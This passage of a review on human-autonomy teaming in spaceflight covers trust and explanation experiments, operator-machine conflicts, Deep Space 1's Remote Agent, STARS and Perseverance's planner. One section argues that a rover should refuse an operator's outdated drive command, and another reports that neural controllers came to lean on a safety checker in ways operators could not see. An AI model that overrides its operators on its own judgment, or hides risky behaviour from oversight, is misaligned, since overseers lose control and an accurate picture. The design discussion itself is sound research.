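In a later experiment, *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) also made the assistant fallible. They divided 30 people into three groups, whose assistant had high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone again had one session with explanations and one without. Performance, stated trust, situation awareness and people's confidence in their own answers were all higher with explanations. The paper does not list workload among the improvements.

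This is the most direct evidence in the Daphne studies that explanations can help. But the assistant's accuracy had no significant effect on trust, though it did affect performance, workload and confidence. If people trusted an inaccurate assistant as much as an accurate one, and explanations made them trust it more, some of that extra trust was undeserved.

The design makes it hard to judge whether accuracy affected trust. The researchers could compare each person's results with and without explanations, but each person experienced only one level of accuracy, so they had to compare groups to measure its effect. If each group had ten people, a difference between two groups would have to be at least about 1.3 standard deviations for the researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Accuracy may well have affected trust by less than that. Selva told TWiT that in later studies trust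 rose and fell depending on whether Daphne had been right, which suggests that people notice mistakes as they happen.

As in the example with ten faults, the gain in performance doesn't show whether people relied on the advice more appropriately. To show that, researchers have to count separately how often people accepted good advice and how often they rejected bad advice.

### "Likely" or 60 percent?

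*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, by Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment comparing basic explanations, which described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, with advanced ones, which gave numbers and detailed justifications. Each participant had one session with each type. Both sessions included scenarios where the evidence clearly favored one diagnosis and others where it left more uncertainty.

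All measures, including performance, trust, reliance and confidence, declined significantly under high uncertainty. The decline in trust and reliance isn't necessarily bad, because people should depend less on a less certain diagnosis. The advanced explanations improved performance particularly when uncertainty was high.

The clogged filter shows why numerical probabilities might help. Suppose replacing the wrong part wastes 40 minutes, and inspecting the filter takes 10 minutes and shows which part is at fault. If Daphne gives a 90 percent probability that the filter is clogged, replacing it immediately wastes an average of 4 minutes, so the inspection isn't worth the time. At 60 percent, the average waste is 16 minutes, so the crew should inspect first. Daphne could describe the clog as "likely" in both cases, and the crew couldn't use that word to decide between them. The calculation works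 only if the probabilities are calibrated.

The advanced explanations added both percentages and justifications, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. People may have used the justifications to check the diagnosis, or they may have ignored them and read only the percentages. This matters for a spacecraft because a percentage takes up only a few bytes and can be read at a glance, while a justification takes longer to produce and read. The experiment also had no condition without explanations, so it doesn't show what effect the basic explanations had.

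Dutta and colleagues' summaries of the 2025 and 2026 experiments give the direction of the effects but not their size. An explanation that leads to one more correct diagnosis per session would be well worth reading, but a crew might reasonably decide that one more every ten sessions doesn't justify the reading time.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) use a dynamic simulator to evaluate how the type of explanation affects performance, workload, trust and situation awareness, and which type people prefer. Preference needs a separate measure because people may like an explanation that doesn't help them. For the same reason, the operators' confidence in JPL's planning exercises is limited evidence that explanations help.

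### Trusting a system that is right 67 percent of the time

In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) studied trust in a less reliable system. Twelve people supervised simulated software that classified satellite data by whether it showed troop movements. The software was right 84 percent of the time in some sessions and 67 percent in others, but participants didn't know these figures. They could accept a classification without checking it, or open the images and other data before agreeing or disagreeing.

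How much participants should rely on the system depends on how reliable it is, as a calculation with invented skill levels shows. Suppose a participant correctly overrules 75 percent of the wrong classifications but also mistakenly overrules 22 percent of the right ones. With the less reliable system, this raises the participant's accuracy to about 77 percent, from the 67 percent they would get by always agreeing. With the more reliable system, it lowers their accuracy from 84 percent to about 77 percent.

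Rindfuss and colleagues mainly wanted to predict how much participants said they trusted the system. The task paused every 45 seconds while participants rated their trust on a slider, which produced 2,304 ratings. The researchers also recorded brain activity, heart rate, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements and clicks. A statistical model based on these measurements and participants' backgrounds accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in ratings from trials it hadn't used before.

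This could eventually let a spacecraft estimate trust without interrupting the crew. But the new trials came from the same 12 people on the same days, and Rindfuss and colleagues say future work should test the model on new people. Some of what it predicts may be about the person rather than the machine, since a few participants reported consistently low or high trust even as they worked with systems of different reliability. Software that detects high trust would also need data on the machine's reliability before it could warn anyone about relying on the machine too much.

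The study also varied the machine's style of language, under the label "explainability". One version described its confidence in short, robotic phrases and the other in more natural language. Neither gave the participant a reason to think a particular classification was right. The results are therefore relevant to how a machine should express its confidence, but they provide little evidence about whether explanations help.

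### When do experts want an explanation?

Air traffic controllers are in some ways a better model for spacecraft operators than students, because they are trained professionals who make safety-critical decisions under time pressure. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) tested software that suggests how to keep aircraft apart. The participants were 11 experts, with an average of 15 years of operational experience, and 10 students near the end of their training.

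Everyone used two displays. The "black box" showed only the suggested routes and instructions. The other display added a heat map, with green areas where an aircraft could safely turn and red areas where it couldn't. This map showed the alternatives the software had explored, unlike heat maps that mark which pixels influenced a neural network. A controller who wanted to turn an aircraft left could see why the software had suggested a right turn instead.

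| Measure | Heat map compared with black box | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, from brain activity | Lower | 0.034 |
| Willingness to use the tool | Higher | 0.048 |
| Expected effect on work performance | No significant difference | 0.620 |

The display accounted for only 1.6 percent of the total variation in the workload measure. This understates the effect, because most of the variation came from differences between people. The display accounted for about a fifth of the variation within individuals. The last row of the table shows whether controllers thought the tool would make them faster and more accurate, rather than their actual performance.

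In interviews, the experts favored the black box. They worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide critical information, and participants generally saw it as more useful for training and planning than for live traffic. These views don't necessarily contradict the willingness scores, because the questionnaire and the interviews asked different things, and someone can like a tool without wanting it on the screen during a busy shift. The experts also wanted more explanation before they would trust the software, and training is a natural place to provide it.

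For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues interviewed eight licensed air traffic controllers (ATCOs) about an imagined AI that suggests how to resolve a conflict between aircraft. They asked the controllers in which situations they would need an explanation.

| Situation | Controllers who needed an explanation, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 |
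| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the AI | 6 |
| Understanding why similar cases got different advice | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the AI | 4 |
| Agreeing with the AI | 1 |

The controllers most often needed explanations for tasks that could wait until they had dealt with the traffic. They tended to rank safety as their most important goal, and reports and talks with supervisors as the least important, though the differences weren't statistically significant. Five of the eight saw no need for an explanation when they doubted whether to trust a new system. One said that a controller who distrusted the system would probably be skeptical of any explanation.

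Several wanted short messages or a "Why?" button during live work, and more detail afterwards. That would also suit a crew fixing a fault. But if people ask for explanations mainly when they disagree with the machine, they will miss the mistakes they share with it. For example, if a sensor has failed but the assistant's diagnosis is a faulty filter, an astronaut who also suspects the filter may not ask for an explanation. For dangerous or hard-to-reverse actions, the assistant should therefore display its main evidence without being asked.

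Fennedy and colleagues also review an earlier European project, MAHALO, which varied both how much the software revealed and how closely its advice matched the controllers' own way of working. The match significantly affected outcomes such as acceptance and workload, but the amount revealed did not. Improving the advice may help experts more than explaining advice they wouldn't have chosen.

### What astronauts asked of a voice assistant

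Explanations were also not the main concern in interviews about voice assistants published in 2025. Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson, in *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, spoke for about half an hour each with three astronauts and 12 engineers, scientists and instructors. The astronauts had spent roughly 900 days in space between them. Four requirements emerged:

- The assistant should adapt to the task and let users choose how much it says.
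- It should work every time. One engineer asked for "ten times out of ten".
- It should work without a connection to Earth.
- It should combine speech with visual information.

The astronauts commented mostly on control and what they could see. One warned that a person waiting for a voice to reply could lose situation awareness. Another wanted local control over the information in the helmet visor because there might be no connection to mission control. The third imagined asking for a route map during a spacewalk and having it removed when it got in the way.

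Bensch and colleagues recommend explanations that include where an answer came from and how confident the system is. They present these as a way to meet the demand for reliability, since a crew far from Earth would have nobody else to ask. The recommendation is reasonable, but it is partly their own interpretation, supported by earlier research. Asked directly about explanations, respondents in Anderson's survey mostly wanted decisions to be fully explainable. When the interviewers asked an open question about essential requirements, people talked more about whether the assistant would work at all.

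The problems with speech in HERA support their priorities, because an assistant can't give a useful explanation if it has misheard the question. Speech recognition and language models have improved a lot since those tests, and Selva said in 2025 that generative AI had almost solved the interface problem. A modern assistant would probably have much less trouble understanding its crew, but a spacecraft would have to run the software on board.

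### From simulated faults to a real spacecraft

A trained crew shortly after launch would resemble the HERA crews more than the students in the laboratory. But later in a mission to Mars, an astronaut may have to repair equipment more than a year after last practicing on it, having forgotten some of the training. The astronaut may then benefit from an assistant almost as much as the students did, especially if the chart doesn't cover the fault. A 45-day mission is too short to show how much people forget over a year.

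The small samples give more reason to doubt the size of the effects than their direction. In a small experiment, an effect usually has to look large to reach significance, so significant results tend to overestimate it. This may partly explain the early Daphne results. All the tests of Daphne also came from one research group, which used related software and similar faults, so a weakness in the simulator or in the choice of faults could affect every experiment in the same way.

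The stakes were also low. Selva points out that everyone in a simulation knows the emergency isn't real. Real danger could make people accept the first plausible diagnosis or check it more carefully. A 20-point drop on a workload questionnaire in a simulation doesn't show which would happen in a cabin with rising carbon dioxide.

The biggest difference may be that the researchers knew the cause of every fault. They needed to know the causes to score the answers, but this favors software that chooses from a list, and on a real spacecraft the cause may not be on the list. The Texas A&M team tried to make some scenarios more realistic by adding simultaneous faults and failures that spread from one system to another.

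Suppose an assistant gives a 70 percent probability to a clogged filter and 30 percent to a bad sensor because its model includes only those two causes. If there is a 20 percent chance that the real cause is something else, the correct figures are 56 and 24 percent. The assistant's explanation may still cite real readings that fit a clogged filter, and a more advanced explanation would make the same case in more detail. A display that includes "unknown cause: 20 percent" would help the crew more, though engineers would have to estimate that figure from past missions with different equipment.

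## What do operators and machines come into conflict over, and what reduces it?

An astronaut who disagrees with an automated assistant's diagnosis can ignore it. But if the assistant also controls the valves, it may close one that the astronaut has just opened. Operator-machine conflicts like this, in which the two pursue incompatible actions, can happen even when nothing is broken.

### Four sources of conflict

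Operators' goals can differ from the software's because nobody told the software about one of them. In early 1999, engineers were preparing to let Remote Agent, an AI system, run NASA's Deep Space 1 for six days. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the test plan had the software switch off the camera three times. In March, the spacecraft's managers asked for the camera to stay on because they worried about thermal effects. The test was still two months away, so the engineers could still change the plan.

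Operators and spacecraft can also come into conflict because their beliefs differ. A program's "beliefs" are the values it stores and acts on, such as the battery charge. Hitomi's software, for example, kept correcting a rotation that didn't exist. An operator who had seen the star tracker's readings would have wanted it to stop.

It can be unclear whether an operator's command or the software's goal takes precedence. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes software that treated a goal as a state to maintain. If the goal was to keep a device on and the device went off, the software would turn it on again. That is the right response to a glitch. But if an operator switched the device off by direct command and left the goal in place, the software might undo the command unless a rule settled which took precedence.

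Finally, a command that was right when it left Earth can be wrong by the time it arrives, because the spacecraft has since changed its plan.

These conflicts can look the same from the ground, since in each one the spacecraft does something its operators didn't want, but they need different remedies. For example, more evidence about a plume won't settle whether the plume matters more than the map. *What the heck is it doing?*, by Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, divides conflicts into those over goals, shared resources and knowledge. An outdated command would count as a knowledge conflict in that scheme, but it deserves separate treatment in space because the communication delay can cause it even when everyone has read the data correctly.

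### Two pilots for one robot

Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, define three degrees of authority over a resource, such as a robot's steering:

- with access, an operator or program can use the resource;
- with pre-emption, it can also take the resource from the other whenever it needs to;
- with a control guarantee, it can keep the resource once it has it.

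If the operator and the machine both have only access to a resource, each has to wait for the other to finish using it. If both have pre-emption, they can keep taking it from each other indefinitely.

Tessier and Dehais describe an experiment at ISAE, a French aerospace institute, in which people searched for targets with a remote ground robot. The robot drove itself until it found a target, and then the operator took over to identify it. At that moment the experimenters triggered a battery failure, which made the robot start back to base. The screen showed this in three places: the battery icon turned orange, the piloting mode blinked, and the words "Back to base" appeared.

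Nine of the 13 operators missed all of this. Eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the video, and they kept steering towards the target while the robot tried to return home. Psychologists call this narrow focus attentional tunneling. Another alarm may not help, because the person is already missing the existing ones.

In a second experiment, with 11 people, the screen replaced the video for four seconds with a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning to base. Nine people gave control back immediately. The other two said they had understood the message but thought they had time to finish before the battery ran out.

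All 11 people became aware of the conflict, compared with four of 13 with the earlier warning. If the two warnings were equally effective, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The message gave everyone the same information the robot had, but two people still disagreed with the robot about how much risk to take.

### Trained for the trap, and caught anyway

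*Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) describes an experiment in which ten light-aircraft pilots flew a simulator with an autopilot that could change what it was doing in three confusing ways. Beforehand, the researchers told the pilots to expect abnormal situations, had them recite the autopilot's logic at least twice, and gave them an hour of training that included all three situations.

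| What the autopilot did | Pilots who encountered it | Noticed | Handled it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed instead of leveling off, to avoid flying too fast | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after briefly flying too fast | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Leveled off instead of descending | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The unexpected climb took the aircraft towards another aircraft 600 feet above. Eight pilots climbed too far and said afterwards that they hadn't noticed, although one had reacted during the flight. They were busy entering instructions from air traffic control. When the autopilot disconnected, they were watching the altimeter because they had nearly reached their target altitude, so they saw that the aircraft was still climbing.

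When the autopilot leveled off instead of descending, most of the pilots noticed, but only one said he had understood why. The others thought the autopilot had failed, when it was following two of its rules at once. Pizziol and colleagues suggest that the display could show the cause, in this case excessive speed combined with an inconsistent setting.

Everyone faced the three situations in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of each situation from the effect of the workload at the time. Light-aircraft pilots also have less experience with automation than airline pilots. Still, these pilots had practiced the same situations earlier in the session, so the result suggests that training alone may not prevent conflicts.

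### How a change becomes hidden

The researchers found the three situations in advance with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place. A move, called a transition, can happen only if every place it starts from holds a token.

For a rover, the diagram would have one token for the rover's actual plan and another for the plan the operators know about. Both tokens start at "drive next".

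1. If the operators and the rover change the plan together, both tokens move to "measure next".
2. If the onboard planner changes the plan by itself, only the rover's token moves. The change is hidden from the operators.
3. The operators' command to start the drive needs both tokens at "drive next". One of them has gone, so the transition is "dead", meaning it can no longer happen.

Software can search a design for dead transitions without a list of every mistake a person might make. The search isn't guaranteed to find every conflict, and it can't predict how people will react. It treated the three autopilot situations alike, but the pilots handled one much better than the other two.

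The same pattern occurred by accident in July 2011, during a test of the French experimental drone Ressac. Pizziol and colleagues report that the drone was flying towards its first waypoint when rain began, and a safety pilot took manual control to land it. On the way down, the pilot happened to fly over the waypoint. The software registered the waypoint as reached and moved on to the next part of the plan, but the procedure on the ground didn't advance because the drone was under manual control.

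When the rain stopped, the safety pilot handed control back. The team expected the drone to continue to the first waypoint, but it set off for the second. They thought it had failed and began to panic. None of the three pilots or about a dozen other people at the test worked out what had happened.

### What changes in space

To prevent hidden changes, Pizziol and colleagues propose that the machine either get the operator's agreement before making a change or inform the operator of it. In a cockpit, either takes seconds. When a signal takes 20 minutes to travel each way, getting agreement takes at least 40 minutes and a notice arrives 20 minutes late.

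Perseverance's planner revises its schedule an average of 16 times a day, according to Chien. If it had to wait 40 minutes for approval each time, it would spend almost 11 hours a day waiting. The operators of a distant spacecraft therefore can't avoid hidden changes, but they can agree beforehand which changes the software may make, and write commands that still work after any of them.

The findings on attention apply most directly to a crew member or to someone steering a robot with little delay. A team that reads a rover's data hours later has more time and more people, but the Ressac test suggests that more people aren't enough if they all have the same outdated information.

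Replacing the video display for four seconds is acceptable when a ground robot is driving back to base, but an astronaut guiding a docking may need the picture. A message in the center of the picture, with the view still visible around it, might be a reasonable compromise, though the experiment didn't test one.

### A command that arrives too late

Suppose a rover is in continuous contact with Earth, and a signal takes 20 minutes each way.

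- At 12:00, the rover reports that its arm is stowed and that it will start driving at 13:00.
- At 12:15, an activity ends early. The planner uses the free time for an optional measurement, which will have the arm against a rock until 12:55.
- At 12:20, the 12:00 report reaches Earth. The operators want to leave early, so they send a command to start the drive immediately.
- At 12:35, they learn about the measurement. A correction sent now would arrive at 12:55.
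- At 12:40, the command to drive arrives, with the arm still against the rock.

The operators read their data correctly, and the planner stayed within its permissions. The rover could respond in four ways:

| Response | What happens here | When it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | The rover drives off with its arm against a rock and may damage it | A mistake would do little harm, or the operators know something the rover can't measure |
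| Refuse | It finishes the measurement, reports why it refused, and drives at 13:00 as planned | The command would break a safety limit, or the situation it assumed has changed |
| Ask | It holds the command and sends a question, but the answer can't arrive before 13:20 | The choice needs human judgment and can wait for a round trip |
| Enter a safe state | It stows the arm, cancels the drive and waits for instructions | The software has reason to doubt its own data, and stopping is safe |

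Refusing is the best of the four options here. The operators lose only their early start, whereas if the spacecraft asked them first, their answer would arrive after the measurement had ended. In the same conflict between an astronaut and a robot on one spacecraft, the robot could ask and get an answer in seconds.

A simple calculation shows when obeying is better than asking. Let *q* be the probability that the command is out of date, *H* the harm from carrying out an outdated command, and *D* the cost of waiting for an answer. Obeying has the lower expected cost if

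*q* × *H* < *D*.

If the harm is ten hours of lost work and waiting takes 40 minutes, the rover should obey when *q* is below about 7 percent. A broken arm would be far worse than losing ten hours, so even a small chance of one would justify waiting.

The rover may refuse a valid command because its own data is wrong, for example if a faulty sensor indicates that the stowed arm is out. The rover should therefore report which condition failed and the reading behind it, and operators need a way to resend the command with that check removed.

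A safe state isn't always available either, for example during a flyby or a lander's final descent.

The command "Start the drive as soon as the arm is stowed, but not after 13:30" would have avoided the problem. The rover would have finished its measurement and left at 12:55, five minutes ahead of the original plan. Waiting until the arm is stowed protects the arm, and the 13:30 limit keeps the rover from starting late in the day, when the reason for leaving early no longer applies.

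### A remedy for each source

To resolve conflicts over goals, teams need explicit priorities, which they can work out through the planning and simulation described earlier. They also need to state the limits that everyone takes for granted. On Deep Space 1, Remote Agent's test plan included a simulated fault in which the camera's switch was stuck on. When the managers asked for the camera to stay on, the engineers left this fault active throughout the test so that the software could not switch the camera off. This worked for a short experiment, but on a longer mission a rule to leave the camera on would be safer, because a false entry in the software's record of the spacecraft could affect other decisions.

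When operators and the spacecraft disagree about the facts, both need the evidence. Operators may also have to correct the spacecraft's record, which Remote Agent allowed. In the original six-day plan, operators would have told it partway through that the camera switch was working again.

Commands that may arrive late need conditions and expiry times, which Perseverance's operators already use. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes drives that start as early as possible and continue until a set time of day or until the battery charge falls too low. Plans can't let the charge drop below 40 percent. Chien adds that if a drive has a latest start time, operators may need to set a cutoff for the activities before it. Otherwise, an imaging session that runs long could prevent the drive from starting.

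Where authority is unclear, operators should agree on rules before the mission. For each resource, the rules should specify who can use it, who can take it away and who can keep it. On Deep Space 1, every message between Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software passed through a small manager program. If the operators ended the experiment, the manager cut off Remote Agent's messages and then shut Remote Agent down. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, the operators had a control guarantee. Nayak and colleagues say this design was important in convincing the project that operators could easily take the spacecraft back.

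### When an override adds risk

Giving people an override for everything can add risk. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space-robotics professionals, each from a different company, in November 2023. One company had let people abort its system's operations to increase trust, although its interviewee said an abort at the wrong time could put "the whole scenario at higher risk". The interviewee also said people in the industry want to feel that they can take back control, even where this does nothing for safety.

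Another interviewee worried about operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire" and using up all the propellant. The same person also thought many people in the space community had a false sense of security about autonomy. Both concerns can apply to the same operator, who may leave a system alone for months and then intervene with little recent practice when something looks wrong.

Smith and colleagues recommend that people supervise autonomous systems and intervene directly only when necessary, and that software check the decisions people make under pressure. The advice is sensible, but most of the interviewees were managers and engineers, and only one had worked as a spacecraft operator. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why companies include overrides than of how operators use them.

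An abort command is safer if its effect depends on what the spacecraft is doing. A servicing spacecraft far from its target can just stop thrusting. If it is ten meters away and still approaching, it would drift into the target if it only stopped thrusting, so the abort should make it back away.

### STARS: choose the pilot and set the limits

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's STARS program gives the operator general direction of a satellite while software enforces the safety limits. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe a hypothetical mission in which satellites fly around another satellite to inspect it. Control works as follows:

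1. The operator chooses among several neural networks, trained before the mission with different priorities, such as saving fuel or finishing quickly. The display shows the path that each is expected to take.
2. The operator sets the safety limits and ranks them by importance.
3. During the flight, the chosen network proposes each thrust or turn.
4. A separate program, called run time assurance, passes the proposal on if it is safe and changes it if it isn't.
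5. If the operator finds the result unacceptable, a scripted command can override the network.

The program that checks proposals usually makes the smallest change that keeps the satellite within its limits. If *u*<sub>des</sub> is the command that the network proposes, the satellite carries out the command *u* that minimizes

‖*u* − *u*<sub>des</sub>‖²

among all the commands that satisfy every limit. Suppose the satellite may approach its target at no more than 0.40 meters per second and is moving at 0.38. If the network proposes a thrust that would add 0.05, the program reduces it so that it adds 0.02. For a few limits that don't fit this method, such as total fuel use, the program can instead switch to a backup controller.

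The limits include distance from other spacecraft, speed, temperature and battery charge. The satellite must also stay on paths where it would miss its target even if its thrusters failed, so an operator who aborts by cutting the thrust should not cause a collision.

The STARS safety program can check any controller, including a person. In a laboratory at Georgia Tech, someone steered a test platform with a joystick while the software kept the platform's sensor from pointing into a forbidden zone. STARS can also limit total fuel use, which could reassure the interviewee who feared that operators would waste the propellant.

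Hobbs and colleagues tested the network and the safety program in simulations and on small drones that imitated the motion of satellites. The drones stayed on task and within their limits despite disturbances. On two kinds of processor suitable for spacecraft, the networks and most versions of the safety program ran in well under 2 milliseconds. The team also connected the operator's display to the drone laboratory, and users could change the network or the limits during a run.

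The tests reported so far show that the software can enforce limits while an operator changes them. They do not show that operators will choose good limits, or that the display helps operators understand the satellite or trust it appropriately. A planned study with experienced spacecraft operators is meant to examine understanding and trust.

The operator can also switch limits off. This may be necessary when a sensor fails, but a limit that one person can remove in a hurry is not really a hard limit. A mission would need a rule for who has authority over each limit. Once the operator has chosen a network, they have few ways to direct what it does next. The team had hoped to let operators adjust the balance between goals during a mission, but the method wasn't ready.

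The safety program can also hide a conflict. In one STARS experiment, networks trained with it came to depend on it in risky situations unless the training penalized them each time the program intervened. An operator watching a satellite run by such a network would see only safe behavior. The team's design includes a timeline of when and why the program intervened, which would show frequent corrections.

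### Let it run, or stop it?

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on May 17, 1999. Its test had shrunk from six days to two, partly because managers wanted to limit the ion engine to about 12 hours of thrust to keep the spacecraft on course for an asteroid in July. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* reports that the developers had extended the software's design in several major ways after they began working with ground operators.

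The software ran the spacecraft for almost a day and dealt with a simulated instrument failure. Then, at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team saw that the software had not shut down the ion engine as expected. According to Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space* (1999), the part of the software that issued commands had suspended, though other parts were still working.

SpaceDaily (1999) reports that the operators let the software run while they analyzed the problem and retrieved diagnostic data, and halted it more than nine hours after the first sign of trouble. If they had stopped it immediately, they might have lost evidence about what had gone wrong. Waiting was probably a small risk because the spacecraft was cruising through empty space and they could take control whenever they chose. It would have been riskier during a flyby.

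By then the experiment had met about 70 percent of its objectives, and the team had to decide whether to let the software fly again. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* quotes a team member saying they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth and never seen the bug. A bug that affected one run in a thousand would have only a 5 percent chance of not appearing in 3,000 independent runs. That it appeared within a day of starting the experiment therefore suggests that something about the flight made it more likely. If so, more runs on Earth might not have revealed much.

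The team found the bug, and JPL reports that analysis showed it was safe to continue without fixing it. On Friday, Remote Agent made a new plan and controlled the spacecraft for six more hours, completing the remaining objectives.

Nayak and colleagues consider this quick approval remarkable and see it as a sign of how much confidence the managers had gained. That confidence is probably part of the reason, but the managers were also approving a much shorter test, they knew what had gone wrong, and the operators had just shown that they could stop the software. The managers could reasonably have agreed to six more hours without being willing to let Remote Agent run the whole mission.

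### A slow handover on Mars

Perseverance's operators introduced their onboard planner in stages, which Waldram calls "crawl, walk, run". The first stage included three trials on Mars between May and July 2023. In the first, the planner controlled the rover for about half an hour, using dummy activities that moved no machinery. The second added radio contacts, sleep and heating. In the third, the planner ran the rover for a whole Martian day with real scientific and engineering work.

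Regular use of the planner began that October, with tight restrictions. Activities could start early or late and take more or less time, but their order stayed fixed. Later, the operators let the planner reorder activities, extend drives and add optional work. They left some of its abilities switched off because the benefit didn't justify testing and introducing them.

More than 150 staff took part in seven training sessions with over ten hours of material. For about six months, each planning team also had a specialist who could explain the planner's behavior. The rollout team reassured scientists with a rule about who controlled what. The planner might adjust the timing of an observation, but scientists would still control the observation's content and the hours when it could happen.

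Before the rollout, engineers had tested the planner extensively. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, count 182 completed test cases and 59 problem reports, compared with six anomalies involving the planner in flight. The mission had aimed to use the planner within 90 days of landing, but regular use began more than two and a half years after landing. The delay let the engineers test the planner on real plans from about 500 Martian days of conventional operations.

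Chien reports that by December 2025 the planner had carried out over 400 plans covering more than 700 Martian days. According to Waldram, the mission had gone back to conventional operations only for a software update and while the Sun blocked communication. Waldram also counts 159 anomaly reports for the whole mission from October 2023 to early 2025, of which 25 were related to the new way of working. None of those 25 made the operators suspend the planner, and many more concerned problems caught on the ground than problems on the rover. In one case, a flaw led the rover to reject a plan the operators had sent.

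The gain in productivity is harder to measure. Chien estimates from an informal analysis that optional activities added about 7.7 percent to the rover's other activities. This counts activities rather than their scientific value, and operators might have fitted some of them into a conventional plan. It also leaves out the rover's energy savings, which reduce the number of days it needs just to recharge and which Chien considers the more valuable benefit. But planning a day's work took 6.5 hours on average, according to Waldram, though one of the project's aims was to make five-hour planning possible.

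### Was it testing, training or explanation?

Waldram writes that people came to trust the planner once operators were used to the new kind of plan, the developers had checked their ground model, and the mission was saving time and energy. In this account, people accepted the planner mainly because they saw it work. That is plausible, but Waldram was on the planner's team, and the slides include no measurements of trust.

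Testing probably prevented many conflicts. Without it, operators on the Mars mission might have run into the 59 problems that engineers found, and could easily have mistaken them for decisions by the planner.

Training probably helped too, because the planner changed how almost everyone on the mission worked. The flight simulator study is a reason not to credit training alone, since pilots can learn a system's rules and still miss what it does when they are busy. But a rover team usually has hours to study the data, so the pilots' failure may be weak evidence of how well training worked for Perseverance.

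Explanations were also available from the start. Operators had Crosscheck, engineers had a tool that could rerun the planner's code from the conditions on Mars and trace each scheduling step, and the specialists could answer questions in person. Any of these may have kept an unexpected schedule from becoming a dispute, but the mission's published figures don't include how often people used them or whether the explanations changed anyone's mind.

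The mission introduced all of this to the same people within a few months, so we can't tell from its record how much each part contributed. The planner's simplicity may have mattered as much as any of them. The planner follows rules that an engineer can work through by hand, and a less predictable one might have met more resistance after the same tests and training.

The mission also had practical reasons to keep using the planner. Perseverance's power source weakens every year, so saving energy becomes more valuable. Returning to conventional operations for some kinds of work would have meant maintaining two sets of tools and training people in both, which would have increased the risk of mistakes. Operators could therefore have kept using the planner even if some doubted it.

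Continued use doesn't show that the operators relied on the system appropriately, either. There were only six anomalies in more than 400 Martian days, so the operators rarely had a faulty decision to catch. A team that checked every schedule carefully would have had almost the same record as one that approved everything.
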